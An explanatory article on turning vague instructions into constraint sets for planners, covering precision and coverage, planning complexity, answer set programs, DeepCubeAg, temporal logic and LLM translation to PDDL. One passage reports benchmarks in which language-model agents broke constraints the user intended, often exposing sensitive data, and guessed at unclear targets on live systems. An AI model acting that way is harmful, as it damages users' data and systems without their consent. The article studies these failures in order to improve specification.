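# Specifying vague natural-language goals as sets of constraints for planning agents

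## What a planner needs and what a vague instruction leaves out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose actions in advance to achieve a goal. A planner, whether it directs a household robot or a program that administers computers, needs a test that separates successful outcomes from failures. People rarely supply one when they ask a robot to "set the table" or "put the banana near the apple", and many final arrangements fit those words, including some that the speaker would reject. Goal specification replaces the instruction with constraints, which are conditions that an outcome or a plan either meets or fails. Together, the constraints define the set of outcomes that the planner may treat as success.

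### States, actions and plans

Classical planning, which *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) traces back to the STRIPS system of 1971, models the world as a set of possible states and actions that move between them. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025) gives the usual definitions. The designer chooses predicates, which are named properties or relations such as on(cup, table). A state is the set of such statements that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change what is true afterwards. For example, picking up the cup requires an empty gripper and leaves the gripper full. The function f(a, s) gives the state that results from taking action a in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from the initial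 state, uses each action only when its preconditions hold, and ends in a state in S_G, the set of goal states. Plans are usually measured by their length, and a plan is optimal if no shorter one exists.

The designer names a few statements that must be true at the end instead of listing the goal states one by one. Every state in which those statements are all true belongs to S_G, the set of goal states. Suppose the goal of setting a table consists of on(plate, table) and on(fork, table). If twenty other statements about the room can each be true or false independently, then 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, satisfy the goal. In some of them, a vase is broken. A classical planner distinguishes among these states only by the length of the plan that reaches them.

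Markov decision processes (MDPs) drop the assumption that an action's result is certain. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P_a(s′|s) and costs c(a, s). Since the agent cannot foresee its path, it needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. It looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal state. As before, the goal is specified as a set of states.

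### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Instructions leave S_G open for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Put the cup to the left of the teapot" is ambiguous when the speaker and the robot face each other across the table, because the speaker's left is the robot's right. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) lists such observer-dependent terms among the ambiguities that cause robots to fail. Each complete interpretation, or reading, has its own set of acceptable outcomes. Here the two sets do not overlap, so a robot that picks the wrong reading fails even if it carries it out perfectly.

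An instruction is vague when it has borderline cases. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example "Clean this table thoroughly". A table covered in crumbs fails and a freshly scrubbed one passes, but a table with one faint ring could be judged either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness*, a speaker can settle an ambiguity by declaring which meaning was intended, but cannot settle a borderline case this way, because no meaning of the word ever included an exact cut-off. A robot that asks "how clean is thoroughly?" may well get a useful answer, but the user will be making a new decision, and two users (or one user on two days) may decide differently.

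An underspecified request has a clear meaning but omits a detail that affects whether the result is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of an order of filet mignon, which doesn't specify whether the meat should be raw or cooked. A customer will object to raw meat in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. A request for a household robot to bring a steak to the table leaves out the same detail. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) treats such omissions as normal, because speakers rely on shared context and expect listeners to infer the rest. Omissions cause problems when some of the outcomes left open are bad, but they are often harmless. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a girl who asks for a toy rather than clothes has narrowed the range of acceptable gifts without choosing one, and she may prefer the surprise.

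Robotics researchers draw these distinctions differently. Sun and colleagues criticize earlier work for defining the terms in contradictory ways, yet they classify "Pick up the apple on the table" as ambiguous when there are several apples on the table. The phrase has only one meaning, but it doesn't specify which apple. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen tasks, goes further and counts an instruction as ambiguous whenever some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong choice may do harm. That definition works for testing whether a robot notices that something is unclear. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, because the robot may be able to find a missing fact by looking around the kitchen, but it can't learn what counts as "thoroughly" that way.

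### Precision and coverage

The intended set contains all the outcomes the user would accept, whether or not anyone has written them down. The specified set contains all the outcomes that satisfy the constraints actually given to the planner. Two fractions describe how well they match:

- Precision = (outcomes in both sets) / (outcomes in the specified set)
- Coverage = (outcomes in both sets) / (outcomes in the intended set)

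Low precision means that the constraints admit bad outcomes, and low coverage means that they exclude good ones. In machine learning, coverage is usually called recall. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model with a reward for recall, so that it lists every valid reading of an ambiguous question, and a reward for precision, so that it does not invent extra readings of a clear one. Research on software verification uses the terms "sound" and "complete", but papers define them differently. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a "sound" formula admits only intended behaviour (precision 1) and a "complete" one admits all of it (coverage 1). *Intent Formalization* (2026) swaps these definitions.

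Suppose a planner is told to "put the banana near the apple" on an 11 by 11 grid with the apple in the central cell, and the user would accept any cell within two steps of the apple, counting a diagonal move as one step. This sharp cutoff is a simplification, because nearness comes in degrees. The intended set is the 24 other cells in the 5 by 5 block centered on the apple. A designer who does not know the user's limit might write any of the following constraints.

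| Constraint on the banana's cell | Cells allowed | Acceptable cells among them | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any free cell | 120 | 24 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Same row as the apple | 10 | 4 | 2/5 | 1/6 |
| Within 1 step | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Within 2 steps | 24 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Within 3 steps | 48 | 24 | 1/2 | 1 |

Precision equals the chance that the planner will satisfy the user if the planner picks a cell at random from the specified set, but planners look for short plans. Suppose the banana starts in a corner, five steps from the apple, and each action moves it one step. Under "within 3", every shortest plan makes two moves and leaves the banana exactly three steps from the apple, where the user does not want it. An optimal planner therefore fails every time, even though half of the specified set is acceptable.

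Coverage matters most when the scene changes. The planner needs only one good outcome, and "within 1" normally offers eight. But suppose the apple sits in an open carton whose sides take up the eight cells around it. Sixteen acceptable cells remain, but "within 1" now allows none, so a correct planner will report that the task is impossible. "Within 3" still allows 40 cells, of which 16 are acceptable, so its precision has dropped from 1/2 to 2/5. Such clutter is common. In the experiments in *Interactive and Incremental Learning of Spatial Object Relations from Human Demonstrations* (2023), people carried out commands such as "Place the cup between the milk and the plate" in simulated scenes, and other objects on the table ruled out some placements that would otherwise have fitted the command. A designer who writes the constraint before seeing the table has to guess whether excluding acceptable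 cells or allowing unacceptable ones will do more harm.

Language models make both errors when they write specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests models on translating programming problems from words into formal conditions on a program's inputs and outputs. For a task that required pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1, GPT-5.3-Codex checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so its specification accepted the pair (3, 6). On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a condition so convoluted that it rejected correct solutions. The benchmark can catch such mistakes because its problems have known answers. *Intent Formalization* points out that outside a benchmark, only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Precision and coverage for a real instruction can therefore only be estimated, from examples the user has judged or outcomes the user later accepts or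 rejects.

### Why the difficulty moves into the goal

AI alignment theorists, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have an additional reason to care about goal specification. John Wentworth (johnswentworth on the forum LessWrong) set it out in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Its key property is that a user can retarget it. For example, the program that finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle will find one to Sacramento if it receives a different endpoint.

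Wentworth argues that people mostly plan by constraints, not by generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones, as many people picture search. Take a trip to the grocery store. The calendar is tight, so the shopper looks for a free slot first. Shops are plentiful, so the choice of shop can wait. Frozen food has to go home at once, which pushes the trip towards the end of the day. Each consideration rules out many plans before the shopper has spelled out any of them. A commenter, Leon Lang, suspected that some guessing must remain underneath. The reply was that guessing works for small subproblems but scales terribly with the number of dimensions. The banana grid illustrates this. A random free cell satisfies "within 1" one time in 15. For ten such tasks on ten separate grids, a random arrangement satisfies all ten constraints about once in 577 billion tries, while a planner that takes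 the constraints one at a time has very little work to do.

A planner can also find heuristics by temporarily ignoring most of the constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit becomes a rough guide to which way to go. Wentworth observes that such heuristics depend much more on the surroundings than on the goal, since the same one works for almost any pair of start and end points. If that is right, a capable planner can switch goals with little extra work, and it will be about as good at reaching a badly stated goal as a well-stated one. Much of the difficulty of getting a good outcome then lies in stating the goal well.

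Wentworth gives the deliberately silly example of a farmer who wants the newest hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. This precise-sounding goal makes sense only if the order is linear, so that a hen that pecks a second hen also pecks every hen the second one pecks. If three hens peck each other in a circle, there may be no third place. This is worse than the carton problem, because "within 1" still had a meaning when no cell satisfied it, whereas a pecking circle removes the ranking the goal depends on. The farmer can try to impose an order on the flock or go back to whatever made third place seem desirable. A planner given only the words "third in the pecking order" has no basis for choosing between these options.

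In the comments under Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov raised a serious objection to a different step, the claim that neural networks will come to contain general-purpose search. Wentworth expects this because training favours compact solutions, and one general procedure takes up less room than a separate trick for each task. Vendrov doubted the premise. If it held, he argued, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its parameters, but in practice they could only roughly halve the number before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that halving it is already a lot. Vendrov still wrote that the post had made search inside trained networks seem substantially more likely. Oliver Sourbut thought the post's definition of search was too broad, since it seems to include standard formulas that compute an answer without weighing alternatives.

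Neither objection weakens the point about goals much. A formula also solves exactly the problem it is given. Classical planners are designed to accept any goal in their vocabulary, so for them the argument needs no theory of what training produces. For agents built on language models, the behavioural evidence mostly favours Wentworth. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests the same agents on fully stated tasks and on versions in which part of the instruction is ambiguous or missing. Making the constraints unclear lowered the rate of finished tasks by only 2.1 percentage points on average. But when the constraints were missing altogether, 77.5% of runs finished the task and broke a constraint the user had intended, and another 17.8% broke one without finishing. The agents could still complete the work almost as often, but they lacked the information that separated acceptable ways of completing it from the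 rest. In the runs that the benchmark examined most closely, the most common result was the exposure of sensitive data.

Even a capable agent may guess at what an instruction leaves out instead of asking. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 tasks that involved running live computer systems. The agents guessed when the target of an instruction was unclear, and were hardly more cautious when a mistake would do wider damage.

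## Formal ways to describe a set of acceptable outcomes

Once a designer knows which outcomes the user would accept, the designer must describe them in a notation that a planner can process. A simple notation may be unable to express this set exactly, so the designer has to include some unacceptable outcomes or leave out some acceptable ones. A richer notation can fit the set more closely, but it can also slow planning, either because the description grows when translated into the planner's own language or because the planner has more to track during the search.

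### Partial assignments and conjunctions

The simplest goals fix the values of some variables and leave the rest open. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) treats a state as a complete assignment of values to variables and a goal as a partial assignment. An assignment A specifies the set of all states s for which A ⊆ s, meaning that s contains every value A fixes. The empty assignment specifies the set of all states. On a Rubik's cube, the variables are the 54 stickers and the values are the six colors, so a goal about one face fixes at most nine stickers and leaves the rest open.

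Partial assignments work well when the user doesn't care about the details an instruction leaves out. For example, "Put the cup on the top shelf" fixes the cup's location, and the user does not mind where the spoons are. Partial assignments work poorly for "near". If the banana's row and column on the 11 by 11 grid are two variables, a partial assignment can fix the row, the column, both or neither. Fixing both to an acceptable cell gives a precision of 1 but a coverage of only 1/24. Fixing only the row gives a coverage of at most 5/24, and more than half of the free cells in that row are too far from the apple.

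Predicates avoid this problem. If near(banana, apple) is true in exactly the 24 acceptable cells, a goal with this one predicate has a precision and coverage of 1, although someone still has to define "near". A conjunction, such as on(plate, table) ∧ on(fork, table) ∧ near(fork, plate), requires all of its conditions to hold. This conjunction works for "lay a place for one" as long as every condition is mandatory.

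Planning can be very hard even when the goal is a conjunction. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. No known algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time.

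The gap between memory and time arises because plans can be enormous. With n true-or-false statements there are 2ⁿ states, so for n = 20 the shortest plan could have as many as a million steps. An algorithm can establish that such a plan exists without storing it. To check whether state S₂ is reachable from S₁ in at most N steps, it tries every state S₃ as a midpoint and checks whether S₃ is reachable from S₁, and S₂ from S₃, in at most N/2 steps each. It checks each half by splitting it in the same way. A million steps require about 20 levels of splitting, so the algorithm holds only a few dozen states in memory. But it may have to try a million midpoints at every level, which takes far too long.

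Bylander also showed that planning is at least as hard as any other problem in PSPACE, because actions can imitate the steps of any computation that runs in polynomial memory. The goal then needs only one statement, that the computation has ended in "yes", so a short goal does not guarantee an easy problem. Much of the difficulty comes from the actions, and it remains even if each action has only two positive preconditions and two effects.

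Planning becomes tractable only under severe restrictions. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a plan exists if no action has preconditions, or if every action has only positive preconditions and changes a single statement. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard test problem about restacking blocks, meets the second restriction because the planner can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and is NP-complete even when each action has one positive precondition and one positive effect. Some small cases have remained unresolved for decades. In early 2026, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues were still working on the case where each action has one precondition and one effect, either of which may be negative (*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*).

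These results concern the worst case, and practical problems vary widely in complexity. In *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2011) describe the test problems for the 2004 International Planning Competition, which they drew from applications such as airport ground traffic and power supply restoration. These problems ranged in complexity from polynomial to PSPACE-hard.

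### Disjunctions

Users often accept more than one arrangement. Suppose a table setting has ten items, each with two acceptable places. The fork, for example, may go to the left of the plate or on the napkin. A designer can write one short clause per item, such as at(fork, left) ∨ at(fork, napkin), and join the ten clauses with "and". The whole goal contains 20 atoms, which are basic statements such as at(fork, left).

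STRIPS, the simplest planning language, allows only conjunctions of positive atoms, so the designer has to list each acceptable arrangement separately. Each arrangement uses one of the two places in each of the ten clauses, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements of ten atoms each, or 10,240 atoms in all. With twenty items there would be more than a million arrangements. Both notations describe the same set of outcomes, so precision and coverage are also the same.

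This expansion matters in practice because 11 of the 19 planners in the 2004 competition could handle only STRIPS or slight extensions of it. Hoffmann and colleagues encountered the same growth when they translated the preconditions of actions. In their airport problem, an airplane may enter a segment of taxiway only if no other airplane blocks it, and a naive translation for n airplanes produces 2ⁿ alternatives. They avoided most of the growth by filling in the name of the moving airplane first. Every comparison between two airplanes' names then becomes true or false, and the formula simplifies to one conjunction. The table-setting goal does not simplify this way because the planner can change where the fork is.

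A designer can avoid the list by adding bookkeeping actions. Each item gets two extra actions, one for each acceptable place, that mark it as done. The first use of any of these actions switches off all ordinary movement. The new goal is a conjunction of ten "done" marks. This requires only 20 extra actions and adds ten steps to the plan. However, standard heuristics are unlikely to account for the purpose of the artificial steps, so they may guide the search poorly, a drawback that Hoffmann and colleagues point out for a similar device.

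Formulas are harder to translate into simpler constructs when they appear in actions rather than in the goal. Nebel (2011), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, proved that no translation can do this for general formulas in preconditions if plans may grow only in proportion to their original length. A precondition must be checked every time the agent acts, but a goal formula only at the end. Complexity classes do not capture such differences. As *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) points out, two planning languages can belong to the same class but differ in expressive power, and a translation that makes plans much longer can leave a planner unable to find them.

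A disjunction is correct only if the user would accept either option. Suppose a speaker says "to the left of the teapot" and means one side, but the robot does not know which. Joining the two readings with "or" lets the planner choose whichever side is easier to reach, even if the speaker meant the other. A planner that assigns probabilities to the readings can at least favor the more likely one.

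### "There exists" goals

Many instructions mention a kind of object without choosing a particular one. Levy and Karpas (2022), in *Understanding Natural Language in Context*, use a language model to translate household instructions into goals, and they write these goals with "there exists". A request for sliced tomato on the counter becomes

∃t ∃c (tomato(t) ∧ countertop(c) ∧ sliced(t) ∧ on(t, c)).

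Any sliced tomato on any countertop satisfies this goal. This form also suits "pick up the apple on the table" when there are several apples and the user doesn't care which one the robot takes. Repeating t requires the sliced tomato and the tomato on the counter to be the same one. If the designer instead wrote "there is a sliced tomato, and there is a tomato on the counter", the planner could leave the slices in the fridge and put a whole tomato on the counter.

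Most planners replace variables with the names of actual objects before they search, a step called grounding. "There exists" becomes a disjunction with one part for each object, and "for all" becomes a conjunction. With |C| objects and k nested quantifiers, the result has |C|ᵏ parts. Two quantifiers over 50 objects give 2,500 parts, and four give 6.25 million. Sorting the objects into types greatly reduces the number of parts, since five tomatoes and four countertops allow only 20 combinations.

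Mixing the two quantifiers brings back the problem of the ten items. "Put the cups away" might mean that for every cup, there is a shelf that holds it. With eight cups and three shelves, this goal expands to eight clauses with three options each. A planner that accepts only conjunctions would need a list of all 3⁸ = 6,561 alternatives.

Extra constraints can also make planning faster. Levy and Karpas's system predicts a rough plan along with the goal, such as "go to table, pick up apple", and turns it into constraints on the number of steps, the type of each action and the types of objects used. These constraints leave the planner little to search, but they can rule out every workable plan if the prediction is wrong. When the planner finds no solution, the system prompts the language model for another rough plan, stopping after five.

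### Numeric bounds

Words such as "near", "about" and "a few" often call for numbers. PDDL 2.1, the version of the standard planning language introduced for the 2002 competition, added numeric quantities and time. On the banana grid, a designer can use it to express the intended set as |x_b − x_a| ≤ 2 and |y_b − y_a| ≤ 2, where x and y are the column and row of the banana (b) and the apple (a). Because the apple occupies its own cell, these conditions describe the 24 acceptable cells without listing them. They also remain correct if someone moves the apple, whereas a list of cells would become wrong.

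When a quantity has only finitely many values, as it does on the grid, a bound on it is a shorter way to write a disjunction, and planning remains in PSPACE. When a quantity can grow without limit, the set of states is infinite and planning is in general undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. In both cases, a bound imposes a sharp cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, which soft constraints can replace with degrees of acceptability.

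### Answer set programs

An answer set program describes a goal with rules, so a designer can define new terms and build on them. A rule has the form "A if B₁ and … and Bₘ, and not C₁ and … and not Cₙ". For the table with ten items, two rules are enough once the designer has listed the acceptable places in statements such as ok(fork, left):

```
placed(I) :- at(I, P), ok(I, P).
goal :- #count{I : placed(I)} >= 8.
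```

Under the first rule, an item is "placed" if it is in an acceptable place. Under the second, the goal is true if at least eight items are placed, which is one way to define "set most of the table". Writing the goal as a list of partial assignments would take 11,520 alternatives, because there are 45 ways to choose eight items and 256 ways to place each set of eight.

The solutions of a program are its stable models, also called answer sets. To test whether a set of atoms M is a stable model, a solver first grounds the rules. It deletes every rule with a condition "not C" where C is in M, then removes the "not" conditions from the other rules. The remaining rules contain no negation, so exactly one smallest set of atoms satisfies them. M is a stable model if it equals that set. A program with negation may have several stable models or none.

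In a logic program, "not C" is true whenever the program gives no way to derive C. Logicians call this negation as failure. It is convenient for writing requirements such as "no dirty plates" because the designer does not have to list what every plate should be like instead.

Grounding the rules and then finding stable models takes a lot of computation. Even deciding whether a grounded program has a stable model is NP-complete. *Answer Set Networks* (Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as prohibitive for systems that combine neural networks with logic, and proposes a solver based on neural networks that runs on graphics processors.

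PDDL has had a related feature, derived predicates, since 2004. Rules determine whether a derived predicate is true, and no action changes it directly. For instance, block A is "above" block B if A rests directly on B or on something that is above B. In the worst case, translating derived predicates into a language without them makes either the description or the plan exponentially longer. Bylander found that when actions have no preconditions, deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes PSPACE-complete once rules of this kind govern what follows from each action. Rules that only define the goal cause less difficulty because they don't change what the actions do.

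### Searching for a set of states with a learned heuristic

Heuristic search needs an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. DeepCubeA (2019) trained a neural network to make these estimates for the Rubik's cube, but only for one goal, and each new goal required more than a day of training. *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal, 2024) introduced DeepCubeAg, which trains one network for many goals. The network estimates h(s, G), the distance from state s to the closest state in the set of goal states G.

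The training examples come from random walks. The program generates a start state s₀ and takes a random number of random actions, up to 30 on the Rubik's cube and up to 1,000 on the other puzzles. It describes the final state as a set of atoms, such as "there is a red sticker at position 12", and deletes some of them at random. The goal G is the set of states in which all the remaining atoms are true. G always includes the final state, so it contains at least one state reachable from s₀. Depending on how many atoms remain, G may contain anywhere from one state to every state.

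The network never sees the true distance to G. The program calculates a target for it from the network's own estimates one step ahead:

h′(s, G) = minₐ [c(a, s) + h(f(a, s), G)], with h′(s, G) = 0 if s is in G.

As before, c(a, s) is the cost of an action and f(a, s) the resulting state. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and this target. The estimates on the right-hand side come from an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally so that the targets don't shift constantly. For the cube, the network's input marks each of the goal's 54 stickers as one of the six colors or as unspecified.

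After training, a designer can write a goal as an answer set program that the network has never encountered. The program contains background facts about the puzzle, rules for the goal, a requirement that the goal be true, and a rule that lets the solver include any of the atoms that describe states. The method then works as follows:

1. The solver finds a stable model. The atoms in it that describe the puzzle form a partial assignment.
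2. The method removes atoms from the assignment one at a time for as long as the goal can still be true, so that the assignment describes as many states as possible.
3. A* search, which explores the most promising states first, uses the network's estimates to look for a path from the start to any state that matches the assignment.
4. If the search finds no path, the method bans the assignment and asks the solver for another. If it finds a path whose final state satisfies the program, it returns that path.

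When a goal uses negation, the search can also reach a state that matches the assignment but fails the goal. In slides on the method, Agostinelli and colleagues give the example of a white cross on the white face with no yellow stickers on that face. The smallest assignment for this goal contains only the cross, not the four corner stickers, so the solver cannot derive that any corner is yellow and treats "no yellow stickers" as true. But every corner sticker on a real cube has a color, so the search may well end at a cube with a white cross and a yellow corner, which matches the assignment but violates the goal. This failure cannot occur in programs without negation, because adding facts to them never cancels a conclusion.

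The method then refines the assignment by using the solver to find a stable model that contains all the atoms of the old assignment and at least one more, such as one requiring a red sticker at one corner. The new assignment describes fewer states, and the search starts again. If the program matches the user's intention, the first assignment has a precision below 1, and refinement can raise it, though it also excludes some acceptable states. Once the assignment gives all four corners a color other than yellow, every matching cube satisfies the goal.

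### What DeepCubeAg achieved

Agostinelli and colleagues first tested the network without answer set programs. The tests for the Rubik's cube and two sliding-tile puzzles included 500 random pairs of a start state and a partial assignment. With a limit of 200 seconds, DeepCubeAg solved 99.4% of the Rubik's cube problems, while Fast Downward, a widely used general planner, solved at most 33.8% with any of the three heuristics tested. The comparison leaves out the computation used for training, and DeepCubeAg had two graphics processors for its estimates. On 1,000 existing test problems from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a walled grid, Fast Downward was as successful as DeepCubeAg with two of the heuristics and took less time.

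They then wrote eight goals as answer set programs and tried each one from 100 start states. The goals included patterns that cube enthusiasts like to make, such as a "cup" (a U-shape of seven stickers in one color). The table gives averages, with times in seconds.

| Goal | Solved | Moves | Candidate assignments | Solver time | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube: solved | 100% | 24.41 | 1 | 0.37 | 4.39 |
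| Cube: six crosses | 100% | 13.11 | 1 | 0.41 | 2.14 |
| Cube: cups on four faces | 100% | 24.33 | 42.5 | 34.65 | 374.11 |
| Cube: cup next to a spot | 100% | 17.99 | 27.68 | 38.66 | 241.08 |
| Cube: two opposite checkerboards | 100% | 23.85 | 1 | 0.49 | 4.2 |
| Sokoban: no box can move | 100% | 35.15 | 6.37 | 6.83 | 16.16 |
| Sokoban: boxes form a larger box | 88% | 33.77 | 1.89 | 0.58 | 6.08 |
| Sokoban: boxes at the agent's four corners | 77% | 34.42 | 1.26 | 0.38 | 4.09 |

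In the "six crosses" goal, every face has a cross in the color of its center. A solved cube meets this condition, and so do many unsolved ones, so the shortest path to six crosses is never longer than the shortest path to a solved cube. DeepCubeAg reached six crosses in about half as many moves as it needed to solve a cube, without a list of the cubes that qualify. Its paths were not always the shortest. In a test on 1,000 scrambled cubes, its solutions averaged 22.03 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 20.67.

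The "cups" goal took a long time because the search found no path to most of the candidate assignments. The method tried 42.5 assignments on average and searched for more than six minutes, compared with about four seconds for the solved cube. Agostinelli and colleagues suspect that many of the failed assignments described impossible cubes. Their background rules exclude some impossibilities, such as two stickers from the same piece on opposite faces, but not all of them. For example, no sequence of turns can twist a single corner of a solved cube and leave everything else in place, and a solver without a rule for this can keep proposing unreachable goals.

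The Sokoban failures occurred when the method had banned every assignment the solver could produce. Some of the failed layouts visibly lacked the room to arrange the boxes as required, so the goal may have been impossible from those starts. The experiment doesn't establish this for every failure, since each search stopped after 50 rounds and could have missed a path. Training also contributes to the problem, because every training goal contains a reachable state and the network never learns to recognize an unreachable goal. Agostinelli and colleagues propose training the network to assign a very high cost to unreachable goals, which would let the method discard bad candidates before searching.

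The original method refines a goal by adding atoms without considering why the last state failed, so it may constrain a sticker on the far side of the cube and reach another state with the same yellow corner. *A Conflict-Driven Approach for Reaching Goals Specified with Negation as Failure* (Agostinelli, 2025) improves on this by using the conflicts found during the search to guide the next refinement, which makes paths significantly shorter and can make the search much faster.

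The slides include early results for a goal in which no other sticker on the white face matches the center. The conflict-driven version was faster than random refinement in both drafts of the results table, averaging 2.11 seconds against 36.45 in one and 5.98 against 95.46 in the other. Both versions were faster than a program that expressed the goal without negation, by requiring each of the eight outer stickers to have some other color. That program solved at most 70% of problems in either draft. Its formulation allows up to 5⁸ = 390,625 color combinations. Negation makes some candidates fail, but here it also spared the solver from working through those combinations.

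### Temporal logic

All of these notations describe the final state. Some instructions also concern what happens along the way: "Set the table, but wipe it first, and don't break the vase." Temporal logic describes the whole sequence of states that a plan produces. "Eventually p" holds if p is true in at least one state of the sequence, and "always p" holds if p is true in every state. "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true in every state before that. The instruction becomes

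eventually on(plate, table) ∧ always ¬broken(vase) ∧ (¬on(plate, table) until wiped(table)).

The formula "eventually on(plate, table)" holds even if the robot puts the plate on the table and then takes it away. For a plan that ends, the designer can instead write "eventually always on(plate, table)", which requires the plate to be on the table in the last state.

An "always" condition can simplify the search, because the planner can discard any state that violates it, but it may also force a long detour. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid of rooms in which an agent has to reach a red ball. Without further conditions, the shortest plan has four actions. Three constraints raise the number to 14: the agent must never unlock the green door, must visit room 1 at some point, and must have a purple box in room 3 at that point or later. Checking only the final state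 would not enforce the first constraint, since the agent could unlock the door, go through and lock it again. Language models, including GPT-5 and other systems from 2025, did worse on natural-language versions of such problems as the number of constraints rose.

Planners commonly translate a temporal formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of stages that can change stage with each new world state. The table-setting formula needs four stages: the table is not yet wiped, it is wiped but has no plate, the plate has been on the table, and a rule has been broken. The planner then searches over pairs of a world state and a stage, so there are at most four times as many pairs as world states.

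Other formulas need far larger automata. Suppose a waiter has to show a guest each of ten dishes, in any order. The formula is a conjunction of ten short "eventually" conditions, but the automaton has to record which dishes the guest has seen, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If the automaton must have exactly one next stage for every observation, the worst-case number of stages is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, on the order of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

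A planner does not have to build the whole automaton in advance. Ten true-or-false markers, one per dish, record the same information as the 1,024 stages, and the search creates only the combinations it reaches. When the result of every action is certain, planning for temporal goals is still PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as planning for a plain conjunction. Mantenoglou and colleagues similarly use a program called TCORE to translate each problem into an equivalent one without temporal constraints, which an ordinary planner can solve. They did this because no existing planner could handle temporal constraints together with actions whose effects depend on the situation.

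## Translating instructions into a fixed vocabulary

People who use household robots don't write formulas, so someone has to translate their instructions into one of these notations. Language models can now do much of this work. The designer fixes the vocabulary in advance, usually in PDDL, and the model has to express each new instruction using only the predicates and objects in that vocabulary. Some instructions can't be translated faithfully this way, and the model has to detect them.

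### From an instruction to a goal

Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot, "Put a clean cup on the top shelf." A program sends the instruction to a language model with a description of the domain, which defines predicates such as "on" and "clean" and actions such as washing. It also sends a list of the objects in the kitchen, which includes two cups, and often an example of a correct translation. The model replies:

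```
(:goal (and (on cup1 top_shelf) (washed cup1)))
```

The syntax is correct, but the domain has no predicate called "washed". The program returns the draft to the model with this error, and the model replaces "washed" with "clean". A planner then looks for a plan, and a separate validator checks it. If the planner finds no plan, the model receives a message saying so and tries again.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. Their model writes the list of objects, the initial state and the goal. A separate call to a language model, the "critic", compares the result with the instruction. The loop accepts a draft only if it passes every check, and it stops after three failed attempts. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) translate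 instructions for testing video games. Their model writes only the goal, because a program can read the initial state from the game.

The repaired goal for the cup still names cup1, although the user would accept either cup. It excludes every outcome in which only cup2 is on the shelf, so its coverage is below 1. This does no harm unless cup1 is out of reach. A "there exists" goal would allow either cup, but Balyo and colleagues tell models to avoid quantifiers and use as few predicates as possible, because their earlier prompts had produced convoluted goals that were often wrong.

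### How accurate the translations are

In an early test, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave 3,000 instructions to two versions of GPT-3.5 (*Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*). The instructions came from the blocks world and a simplified version of ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. The table shows how often a model's goal was both correct and contained nothing unnecessary.

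| Instruction | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Put a sliced apple on the plate | 100% |
| Set the table for two persons | 100% |
| Build stacks, with each block's position spelled out | 98.7% |
| Move the keychain to the box with three books | 74% |
| Build stacks, with the blocks listed in order | 52.2% |
| Clean up the kitchen | 35% |
| Build stacks in which several blocks share a color | 14.5% |

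The model could fill in what "set the table" leaves out, because text about tables and cutlery is common, but it made many mistakes on precise instructions about blocks. When an instruction listed a stack from top to bottom, the model often wrote the blocks in the wrong order. It answered yes-or-no questions about the blocks' positions correctly 40–60% of the time, about as well as guessing. Much of its success came from imitating the example in the prompt. It wrote 32% of twelve-block goals correctly when the example had four blocks, and 99% when the example had twelve.

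"Clean up the kitchen" scored low for a different reason. In 18 of 20 attempts the goal contained everything the researchers required, but 11 of those goals also demanded unnecessary changes. Given "Put Book5 next to Book4", the model also wrote goals that required moving both books to a new place, which fits the words but may not be what the user wanted. When the instruction added "Do not move Book4", the model was right 99% of the time.

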